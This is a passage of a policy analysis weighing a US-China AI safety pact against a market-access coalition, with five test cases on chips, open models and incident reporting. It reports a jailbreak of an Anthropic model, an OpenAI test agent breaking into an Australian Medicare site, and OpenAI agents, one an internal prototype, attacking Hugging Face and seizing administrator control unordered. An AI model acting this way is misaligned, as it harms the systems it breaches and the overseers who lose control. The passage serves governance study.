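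The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. A partner company, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found one in Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic answered that the method had exposed only a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had received no written evidence. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

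On 26 June, the government eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 for selected American companies and agencies. It lifted both sets of restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic had promised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to address the models' security risks and work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future ones. OpenAI, under similar pressure, at first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved.

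The Commerce Department took a frontier model off the market worldwide within hours, which no European regulator has done. Few companies would resist a government that could do so again, and if the United States led the coalition, it could use the same power to enforce the coalition's tests. But the department acted by private letter and, as NDTV Profit notes, neither side explained which technical changes had settled the matter. Other developers therefore could not learn from the case what they had to do.

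A coalition without the United States can threaten to refuse a model only while Washington allows the developer to supply it, as the Fable 5 suspension showed. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before launch, according to IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), but British customers still lost access to it. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the cut-off raised the issue of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

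The damage in June was limited because Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. The 18 days are therefore weak evidence of how Europe would cope if it lost every leading American model, which might happen in a serious confrontation over the rules.

### AI that nobody sells

Market leverage reaches a developer when it sells something. Three kinds of AI can be dangerous without a sale in the coalition.

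Regulators cannot use market access to control a model that a developer uses only inside its own laboratory, because there is no sale to block. This matters more as companies use AI to build its successors, since the most capable system may be used internally for months before anyone outside can buy it. A rule on sales could even make the problem worse. If a model must undergo long testing before release but not before internal use, its developer has a reason to postpone release and keep using the model itself.

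Market access is even harder to use against armed forces and intelligence agencies. The AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes. A government that wants such a model can pay for it, so the developer does not need foreign customers. European sanctions would not deter the Chinese army from using a model that a Chinese company had built for it, and the US Defense Department would not wait for EU certification before using one of its own.

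Open-weight models escape the rules for a different reason. Their developers may earn almost nothing abroad. In another invented example, a Chinese developer gives its model away and earns $400 million a year from related services, with the same 50 percent margin and 30 percent of its sales in the coalition. Its profit there is $60 million a year. It would give that up rather than spend $500 million on tests, and people in the coalition could still download the model.

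Many people already use Chinese open models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of downloads of new open models on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American developers at about 16 percent. *State of AI* (2025) measured use through traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open models handled about 1 percent of the weekly volume in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, averaging about 13 percent.

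Neither count gives the true share. One person can download a model many times and never run it, while a company can download it once and serve millions of customers. OpenRouter attracts programmers who like to compare prices and models, and it does not record models that people run on their own machines. Both counts are about a year old. Even so, Chinese open models had become an ordinary choice for programmers outside China well before the June shutdown. Critics cited by NDTV Profit said the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time to catch up.

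A coalition would have more power over the businesses that host downloadable models than over the developers. It could bar cloud companies and download sites in its territory from offering an untested model, and bar banks or hospitals from using one. That would keep most law-abiding users away from the model, but someone planning an attack could still run a copy on rented machines in another country.

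### Why the condition should fall on the company

The usual condition is on the product: *this model may not go on sale here until it has passed the tests*. A broader one would apply to the seller: *no company may sell AI services here unless every frontier model that it or its affiliates develop, anywhere and for any purpose, has passed the tests.*

In the invented example, the second wording makes the separate version useless, because the developer would lose its customers in Germany if it sold an untested model in Brazil. The developer makes 30 percent of its sales in the coalition, so it would spend $2 billion to comply everywhere rather than lose $9 billion in sales. The coalition would have to account for 6.7 percent of the developer's sales, instead of 2.8 percent, to keep it from leaving, but the rule would cover its models worldwide.

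The same wording covers internal deployment. A regulator still has no right to enter a foreign company's laboratory, but it can stop the company's other sales if the company refuses to let an evaluator in. The United States already does this with medicines. Under a 2012 law, a drug from a foreign factory that refuses or obstructs an inspection counts as adulterated, and officials can stop it at the border. Factory owners in India, for example, usually let American inspectors in, even though the inspectors have no power to force entry.

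A market-access rule would have to apply across companies with the same owner. Otherwise a developer could put its untested models in one subsidiary and its European sales in another. The rule would also need to protect trade secrets, since a developer might prefer to leave the market than to let 20 national regulators examine its unreleased models. Having one trusted evaluator act for all the members would reduce the exposure of those secrets.

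Even this condition has little effect on companies that sell nothing in the coalition. It also invites a stronger response from other governments, because a European rule about what an American company does in California looks much more like foreign control than a rule about what it sells in Munich. Washington could stop foreigners from examining the models by using the same power it used for its June order, which, taken literally, would have prevented British evaluators from testing Fable 5 again. A coalition without the United States could probably use a company-wide condition to obtain test results and incident reports, but regular visits to American laboratories would be hard to arrange if Washington objected.

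### The November chip rules

The United States has already written a company-wide rule for access to advanced chips, based on ownership rather than safety. Chinese companies cannot lawfully buy the best American-designed chips, but for several years they could rent computing power from data centres that had them, mostly in Southeast Asia. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as that business grew.

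A new rule from the Commerce Department restricts it. The rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It works as follows:

1. A supplier needs an American licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give a Chinese-owned company a large amount of computing power.
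2. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together.
3. Ownership depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a subsidiary in Singapore does not help. The same restriction covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other listed countries.
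4. The rule covers chips already installed abroad. A data centre that was serving such customers before publication has 90 days to obtain a licence.

The limit of 750 H100 chips is low. At a practical speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they would take almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre operator's refusal to identify its customers is a warning sign, which the supplier must resolve before shipping anything.

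If Washington enforces the rule, it could hurt Chinese developers badly. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. The Straits Times article *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports this forecast and adds that both sources are now under scrutiny.

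But a developer cannot regain access by behaving more safely. A Chinese company that passed every test on biological weapons would face the same restriction as one that had tested nothing, and an American company that failed them all could keep buying chips. The Bureau says that advanced models could help hostile states build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. That is a reason to deny a rival computing power, but the rule doesn't encourage the rival to test its models, because testing would not restore its access. The rule may even push Chinese companies to depend less on American chips, which would reduce influence that Washington might later want to use for safety.

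Licence officers judge applications case by case, so the Bureau could also approve large rentals for any company, Chinese or not, that submitted its models to agreed tests and let the data centre record its use. A coalition that included the United States could then offer Chinese developers the computing power they want in exchange for compliance. Conditions on sales offer no such reward to developers that release their models for free. Nothing in the rule suggests that the administration intends to use it this way.

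The legal basis for the remote-access restriction is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was not in itself an export, and that it had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access. A court might conclude that the Bureau lacks that authority without the bill.

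The rule also applies to some of Washington's partners. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, and the same month it joined Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil on a list of countries that need a licence for advanced chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. The United Arab Emirates and Israel also signed the declaration. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule imposes a licence requirement on the Emirates and disrupts Israeli chip designers. The Bureau warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Such treatment may make partners hesitate to join a safety coalition in which Washington controls the supply of chips.

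The United States has also given up export controls in trade negotiations. In November 2025, after talks with China, it suspended for one year a rule that extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted companies (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). A safety condition that depended on the same controls could be bargained away in the next trade deal.

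Beijing has leverage of its own. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment, and its export controls on critical minerals helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. China's commerce ministry said the November rule violated understandings between the two countries' leaders and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its pause on restricting sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure on chips goes further.

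## Five test cases: the pact alone, the coalition alone, and both

Governments have signed so little that a fair comparison has to assume generous versions of both proposals. Suppose the pact includes a working incident channel and common pre-deployment tests that both countries have written into national law. Suppose also that the coalition's members require the same tests and let a company sell AI to them only if all its frontier models have passed. The five questions about coverage, risks, checking, penalties and durability then apply to each case, and the weakest answer usually determines the result.

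### Case 1: an agent under test enters a third country's systems

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried to get non-public data from another agency and failed, then succeeded on the Medicare site. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The agent may also have reached three other agencies, according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*.

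The Hugging Face breach three weeks later was much bigger. Both companies are American, but the dates of the breach still show how long a warning can take.

| | Medicare website | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 19 June | 11–13 July, after preparations from 8 July |
| Victim notices | Only after OpenAI's email | By 16 July, when it announced the attack |
| OpenAI finds out | By 12 August | 20 July |
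| OpenAI tells the victim | 10 September | 20 July |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 24 September | 21 July |

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were the attackers, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have had several days to suspect the American government,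 and Washington could not have corrected the mistake because it didn't know who was responsible either.

Under the pact alone, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach to Washington once it found out in August. Washington would not have had to warn anyone else, since the agent had entered neither American nor Chinese systems and Australia is not a party to the pact. American officials would probably have told Canberra anyway, because the two countries are close allies. Indonesia or Brazil could be less sure of being told about a similar breach.

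A coalition that included both the United States and Australia could require the developer to warn the victim's government directly. If it used New York's 72-hour deadline, the Australian government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". However, a first notice doesn't have to wait for that. A coalition without the United States could make the same warning a condition of sale. Developers would probably accept it, because sending a notice costs almost nothing.

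No deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, which it found by searching billions of past test and training runs. To catch an escape sooner, a rule would have to require monitoring during the test. Even then there would be little time to respond, because Willison's timeline shows that the Hugging Face agents gained administrator control of several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. The result of this case therefore depends mostly on whether the developer notices the escape at all.

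The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI sent its email to a mailbox for tips from the public, staff did not find it for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. A shared list of offices that answer day and night would fix much of this, and governments could draw one up without a pact or a coalition.

A warning also does not explain the causes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the Hugging Face agents for METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, and describe the inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI had asked for the inquiry and, Forlini reports, confined it to events between 7 and 13 July. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.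 In aviation, an annex to the Chicago Convention makes the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it, and entitles the country that built the aircraft to take part. A coalition could give a victim's government a similar right to logs and interviews, whereas the pact would give that right to two governments at most.

The coalition has less to offer if the agent belongs to a Chinese developer that sells nothing to coalition members. Only Beijing could then demand the facts from the company, and only the pact would oblige Beijing to share them, in this case with Washington. Such an escape is a realistic possibility, since Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, have said that their models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). With both arrangements, a country like Australia would have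 two ways of hearing about an escape, though the pact would help only if Washington passed the message on.

### Case 2 (hypothetical): a Chinese developer publishes a model with strong hacking ability

A developer in Hangzhou is about to publish the parameters of a model that can break into most hospital networks without human help. Only the Chinese government can stop the publication in time, so the pact works better here than in any other case. Chinese regulators would run the common test, see the score and forbid publication. The United States could easily tell whether they had forbidden it.

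Beijing has reason to agree, since criminals could use the model against Chinese hospitals too. Chinese officials have discussed with the industry whether to restrict overseas access to advanced models, according to *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, an opinion article in The Indian Express by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. This is not strong evidence of concern about safety, because restricting overseas access also keeps technology from foreign competitors, and the same model could remain freely available in China.

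The coalition alone, with or without the United States, would act mostly after the fact and would mainly stop law-abiding users from using the model. If the United States were a member, the coalition could also offer chips in exchange for testing, but a developer that already trains on Chinese chips would have little reason to accept.

A ban would make defenders' work harder. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team had first tried to fight the July attack with closed American models, whose safeguards blocked its requests. The team used an open Chinese model instead, Roytburg reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. If a coalition had banned that model for being good at hacking,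 Hugging Face would have lost a useful tool.

With both arrangements, the governments could delay publication instead of forbidding it. The developer might give the model to security teams in many countries, under identity checks of the kind Reddy proposes. It would then publish the model 90 days later, once software companies had repaired the flaws the model could find. The pact would provide for the delay, and most of the software companies would come from coalition countries. Hospitals that run old equipment might need more than 90 days, but they would still be better off than with no warning.

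Whether any of this works depends on how much Beijing values the influence it gains from open models. China offers them to developing countries through its World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which 29 countries agreed in July to establish. Beijing would see a rule that stopped only Chinese developers from publishing such models as an American attempt to end that influence, so the same test would have to apply to open-weight models from American companies.

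### Case 3 (hypothetical): a company sells a model that helps make biological weapons

Suppose an American company is about to sell access to a model that would give a beginner usable help with making a dangerous pathogen. Under either the pact or a coalition that includes the United States, an American law would require a test and let a regulator stop the sale. For American developers, the pact could therefore fully replace the coalition, and it would also cover Chinese developers. Developers in France or Canada would face such rules only if their own countries had them, as France does through the EU.

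A coalition without the United States would have to rely on access to its market as leverage, and the US government could still forbid the company to show an unreleased model to foreign evaluators.

In a speech to the Security Council on 23 September, Amodei suggested that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to check each other's promises, and later a global alert system, Roytburg reports. Such a ban is a sensible first subject for talks, but it would add little. The 1972 convention already forbids its members to make biological weapons by any means, and terrorists would ignore a new ban as they ignore the old one. A promise to make companies test their models and withhold the dangerous ones would do much more.

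Both arrangements have the same weakness in testing. Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they rely on written questions and harmless laboratory tasks. A model that passes these tests might still help someone make a pathogen in practice. Whichever arrangement they chose, governments could add a second barrier by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

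The pact's weakness is that it might not last. Members of Congress who voted for a testing law as part of a deal with China would probably want to suspend it if China cheated or walked out. A quarrel over Taiwan could then end the testing of American models, even though they would be as dangerous as before. If Congress writes a law that survives the end of the pact, the pact mainly adds China's participation. Otherwise, a coalition law that stands on its own is the safer choice.

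### Case 4 (hypothetical): a government-backed project trains a model it never sells

A government pays for a large data centre, trains a model for its intelligence services and tells nobody. Even a model that is never sold can affect outsiders, as the July breach showed. OpenAI (2026) said that one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release and deactivated afterwards. Forlini reports that this prototype led the attack. OpenAI admitted its part within ten days of the break-in, but an intelligence service might never admit to a similar attack.

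A coalition has almost no power over a nonmember's project that sells nothing, although American chip restrictions could slow a Chinese one. Members could bind their own projects, including any frontier model that several middle powers built together, but they would be tempted to exempt them.

The pact at least includes the two governments most likely to run a project of this kind. But both would presumably value a model that finds weaknesses in a rival's networks, as Reddy notes, so they are very unlikely to promise to test secret models while the other side observes.

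A more modest promise might survive, in which each government agrees to keep such models off public networks and to warn the other at once if one escapes, much as Washington and Moscow agreed in 1971 to report nuclear accidents. Nobody could check the first part, and the only penalty for breaking either part would be the other side's reaction. Each government would still have a selfish reason to give the warning, because an escaped military model would look like an attack. Whether it gave the warning would depend on whether its leaders feared that misunderstanding more than they wanted to keep the project secret. Adding a coalition would hardly change this.

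### Case 5 (hypothetical): a frontier developer moves to a state outside both arrangements

An American developer that dislikes the tests moves its headquarters, top engineers and training work to a country that has joined neither the pact nor the coalition. The host government welcomes the investment and does not ask about safety.

The pact imposes no duties there, but the two powers could do much to hinder the developer by agreeing to withhold chips. The developer would need roughly 100,000 of them for a large training run, and few suppliers could deliver that many. If only Washington refused, a Chinese supplier might step in. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Huawei has already bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and that Washington scrambled to make a counteroffer. A pact without a clause on chips would leave the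 two countries competing to equip the refuge.

The coalition can reach the developer through the developer's customers. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance left China in 2017, moved several times and for years would not name a headquarters. In 2023 it pleaded guilty in an American court and agreed to pay more than $4 billion, because it had served American customers without proper controls against money laundering. The case shows that a company can't escape a country's regulators while it keeps customers there. But the plea came six years after Binance left China, and a frontier developer could train many models in that time.

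A coalition that includes the United States has the most leverage over the developer, because it can withhold both customers and chips. A coalition without the United States can withhold only its market, though that might be enough. If the developer is willing to rely on the host government's money and sell nothing abroad, the case becomes the same as a secret state project, and withholding chips is the only leverage left. With both the pact and the coalition in place, neither China nor the coalition would supply chips.

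| Case | Pact alone | Coalition alone | Both | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent enters a third country's systems | Washington must learn of an American escape; the victim's government has no right to a warning | Victim's government gets a warning, even without the US if the developer sells to members | Adds some warning of Chinese escapes | Whether the developer notices |
| 2. Chinese open-weight model that can hack (hypothetical) | Beijing can stop publication | With or without the US, mainly keeps lawful users away | Time to repair software before publication | How much Beijing values the influence of open models |
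| 3. Model that helps make biological weapons (hypothetical) | Blocks American and Chinese sales | With the US, blocks American sales by law; without it, relies on the market | Covers nearly all sellers | Whether the American law survives the end of the pact |
| 4. State project that sells nothing (hypothetical) | A warning of accidents at best | With the US, chip limits can slow a Chinese project; without it, almost nothing | Hardly better than the pact | Whether leaders fear an accident more than they want secrecy |
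| 5. Developer moves outside both (hypothetical) | Can deny chips if the pact has a clause on them | Can deny customers; with the US, also American chips | Leaves few suppliers and few customers | Whether the developer needs members' customers |

### Which should come first

In September, Amodei mostly wanted the coalition first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason is that AI now does a growing share of the work of building better AI. The other is that the Hugging Face agents cooperated fanatically on attacks that nobody had ordered. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps.

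1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of continuous access as its employees. Anthropic has committed itself to this.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

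Amodei adds that the steps need not come strictly in this order, and in his speech to the Security Council less than two weeks later, he put some small global agreements first. NDTV reports that he also wants democracies to keep a lead over China "as large as possible" by withholding advanced chips, stopping smuggling and preventing Chinese companies from copying the abilities of American models. Anthropic makes the same argument in a paper about 2028, saying that democracies should avoid squandering their advantage in computing power.

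The lead limits how long democracies can slow down alone. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work. Trump puts the American lead at a year or more. If it is only one year, American developers could slow down for that year and end up level with China, but a second year would put them behind. The two-year version of Amodei's proposal therefore needs China's agreement, so his third step can't wait until the second is finished.

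Salib and Simon Goldstein's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) starts from that need. It argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling China's progress to win a slowdown that binds both countries. Chip controls would then be something to bargain with, whereas in Amodei's plan they protect the lead. An American negotiator can't use them for both, because a control that Washington will never lift gives Beijing no reason to make concessions.

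In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also criticizes the plan's author. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. This is a good objection to a pace that companies set among themselves, but a weaker one to a law, which would also bind Anthropic.

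The Institute for Progress (IFP) also supports working on both at once. It recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways of verifying them. Meanwhile, countries with national AI institutes would work together on similar guidelines and on the technical means of verification. As Fist and colleagues summarise them, the same proposals would extend the American lead to gain time and bargaining power. Negotiators would have to explain to Beijing why the United States wants a joint slowdown while trying to get further ahead.

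### How each could help the other

The coalition's work on its rules would still be useful if a pact came later, because American and Chinese negotiators could adopt a test that had already worked on dozens of models instead of inventing one in a hurry. China might object to a test it sees as Western, so the members should publish the methods and invite Chinese researchers to criticise them.

A pact could help the coalition by weakening the argument that regulation would make American companies fall behind China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used this argument to resist rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, described Chinese dominance as the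 single greatest risk of AI. If both countries required the same tests, a company could no longer say that testing favoured China.

A company that dislikes regulation could instead claim that China was cheating, or that the rules hurt small businesses. Facebook also used the argument about China in 2018 while trying to recover from a personal data scandal that had nothing to do with an arms race. The pact would probably persuade undecided legislators more than it would persuade lobbyists. It would matter most in Washington, since the EU passed its AI Act without any promise from China.

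### How each could harm the other

The greatest danger to the talks is a coalition that both sets safety rules and excludes China. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit, according to Roytburg. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Falcucci makes a milder version of this complaint in a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He thinks it unrealistic to call China authoritarian and a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate.

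In official statements, China has objected more to exclusion than to AI safety. In Washington on 24 September, Xi said both countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. When the foreign ministry criticized Amodei's essay and the San Francisco Declaration, it objected to confrontation and closed groups. These statements don't rule out tests that apply equally to everyone. The November chip rule did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, though such restrictions may be one reason the talks have produced so little.

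Washington may make matters worse by telling other countries to choose sides. In August Reuters described an undated draft letter from the State Department to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The Global Times article *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Under it, governments can't belong to both the American group and initiatives whose expectations conflict with it. The draft does not name China, but an American official told Reuters it was meant to make clear "you can't have it both ways". Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it would change first.

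Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told Global Times that such pressure could produce two separate sets of AI standards. He has an obvious side in the dispute, but the risk is real. A developer in Kenya might have to pass one test to sell to Europe and another for WAICO's members, and officials in the two groups would stop comparing results. Many governments would also refuse to choose between the groups. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, expects developing countries that rely on Chinese goods and investment to reject a division into two economic blocs (McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*). A safety coalition could avoid much of this by letting its members also belong to WAICO, as long as they enforced the common tests.

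In September, the foreign minister of Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned the Security Council that governments must not use safety as a pretext for denying technology to others. Countries in Pakistan's position could find a US-China agreement just as worrying as a coalition of rich democracies, because either might write the rules without them.

This is the duopoly critique, and The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, gives the fullest version. It argues that the Cold War hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident was, whereas nobody has defined an AI incident. If Washington and Beijing settle that definition privately, other countries may have to accept it. The two powers might leave out an agent that copies files from a third country's health ministry, since that threatens neither of them. The Tribune advises India to use the two powers' competition for its market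 to influence the definitions now. It does not ask India to oppose the US-China channel, and it would judge the channel a success if it became part of a wider system that other countries could see and check.

The critique is convincing about definitions but less relevant to speed. Two governments could agree on a list of contact points within weeks, and they should not wait for 191 others. But they could publish a draft of the definition and let other governments comment, which would take very little time or effort.

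A pact could also weaken rules directly if Washington traded them away. The American government already treats technology controls as something to trade, and NDTV reports that its need for Chinese rare earths makes it cautious about new controls. It could promise Beijing not to support the coalition's tests, or ask allies to suspend their own laws during the talks. A smaller country would find such a request harder to refuse than the EU would. There is no public evidence that Washington has done either.

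Starting with the pact is therefore riskier for the coalition than starting with the coalition is for the pact, provided the coalition keeps its safety rules separate from chip exclusion. Negotiators can build on a law already in force, and officials find it harder to trade away than a bill. The incident channel can be set up at any point, because it competes with no law and becomes more useful once companies must report incidents.

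### Signs that talks are displacing rules

Trump gave an early example on 24 September, hours before Xi spoke at the White House. He wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", that this was "China's position also", and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). He was using a supposed agreement with Beijing to argue against new rules at home before the two governments had announced anything.

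- *Ministers postpone a bill because of the talks but can't name the clause that depends on them.* Australia is a good place to look. After a meeting with state leaders, recorded in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference*, Anthony Albanese promised to pass national AI laws early next year, and his government has also agreed to a dialogue with Beijing.
- *The two governments keep meeting but publish no definitions.* If the Miami meeting and the months after it produce no description of an incident, no deadline and no named office, the channel is doing very little.
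- *Newspapers report incidents, but the channel carries no notices.* Governments could publish the number of notices each year without revealing what was in them. A year with several known escapes across the Pacific and no notices would be hard to explain.
- *Developers have changed nothing.* An official can ask a company's compliance staff what they do differently because of the pact. If they can't name a test, a report or a delay, the promise has stayed between governments.
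- *A government uses the pact to cancel a stricter law before an equivalent duty is in force.* Washington might argue that California's SB 53 interferes with its diplomacy, or that Europe should relax the AI Act to match what the two powers have agreed.
- *The regulator loses staff or money while the diplomats gain them.* Inspectors who leave for industry are difficult to replace if the talks fail.
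- *Safety tests appear in a trade package.* If a testing duty is on the same list as soybeans and rare earths, either side can drop it to get a better price for something else.

Some of these signs can have innocent explanations. For example, a government might reasonably delay a bill for three months to match its definitions to a text that negotiators have almost finished. In that case, the adviser should ask to see the text.
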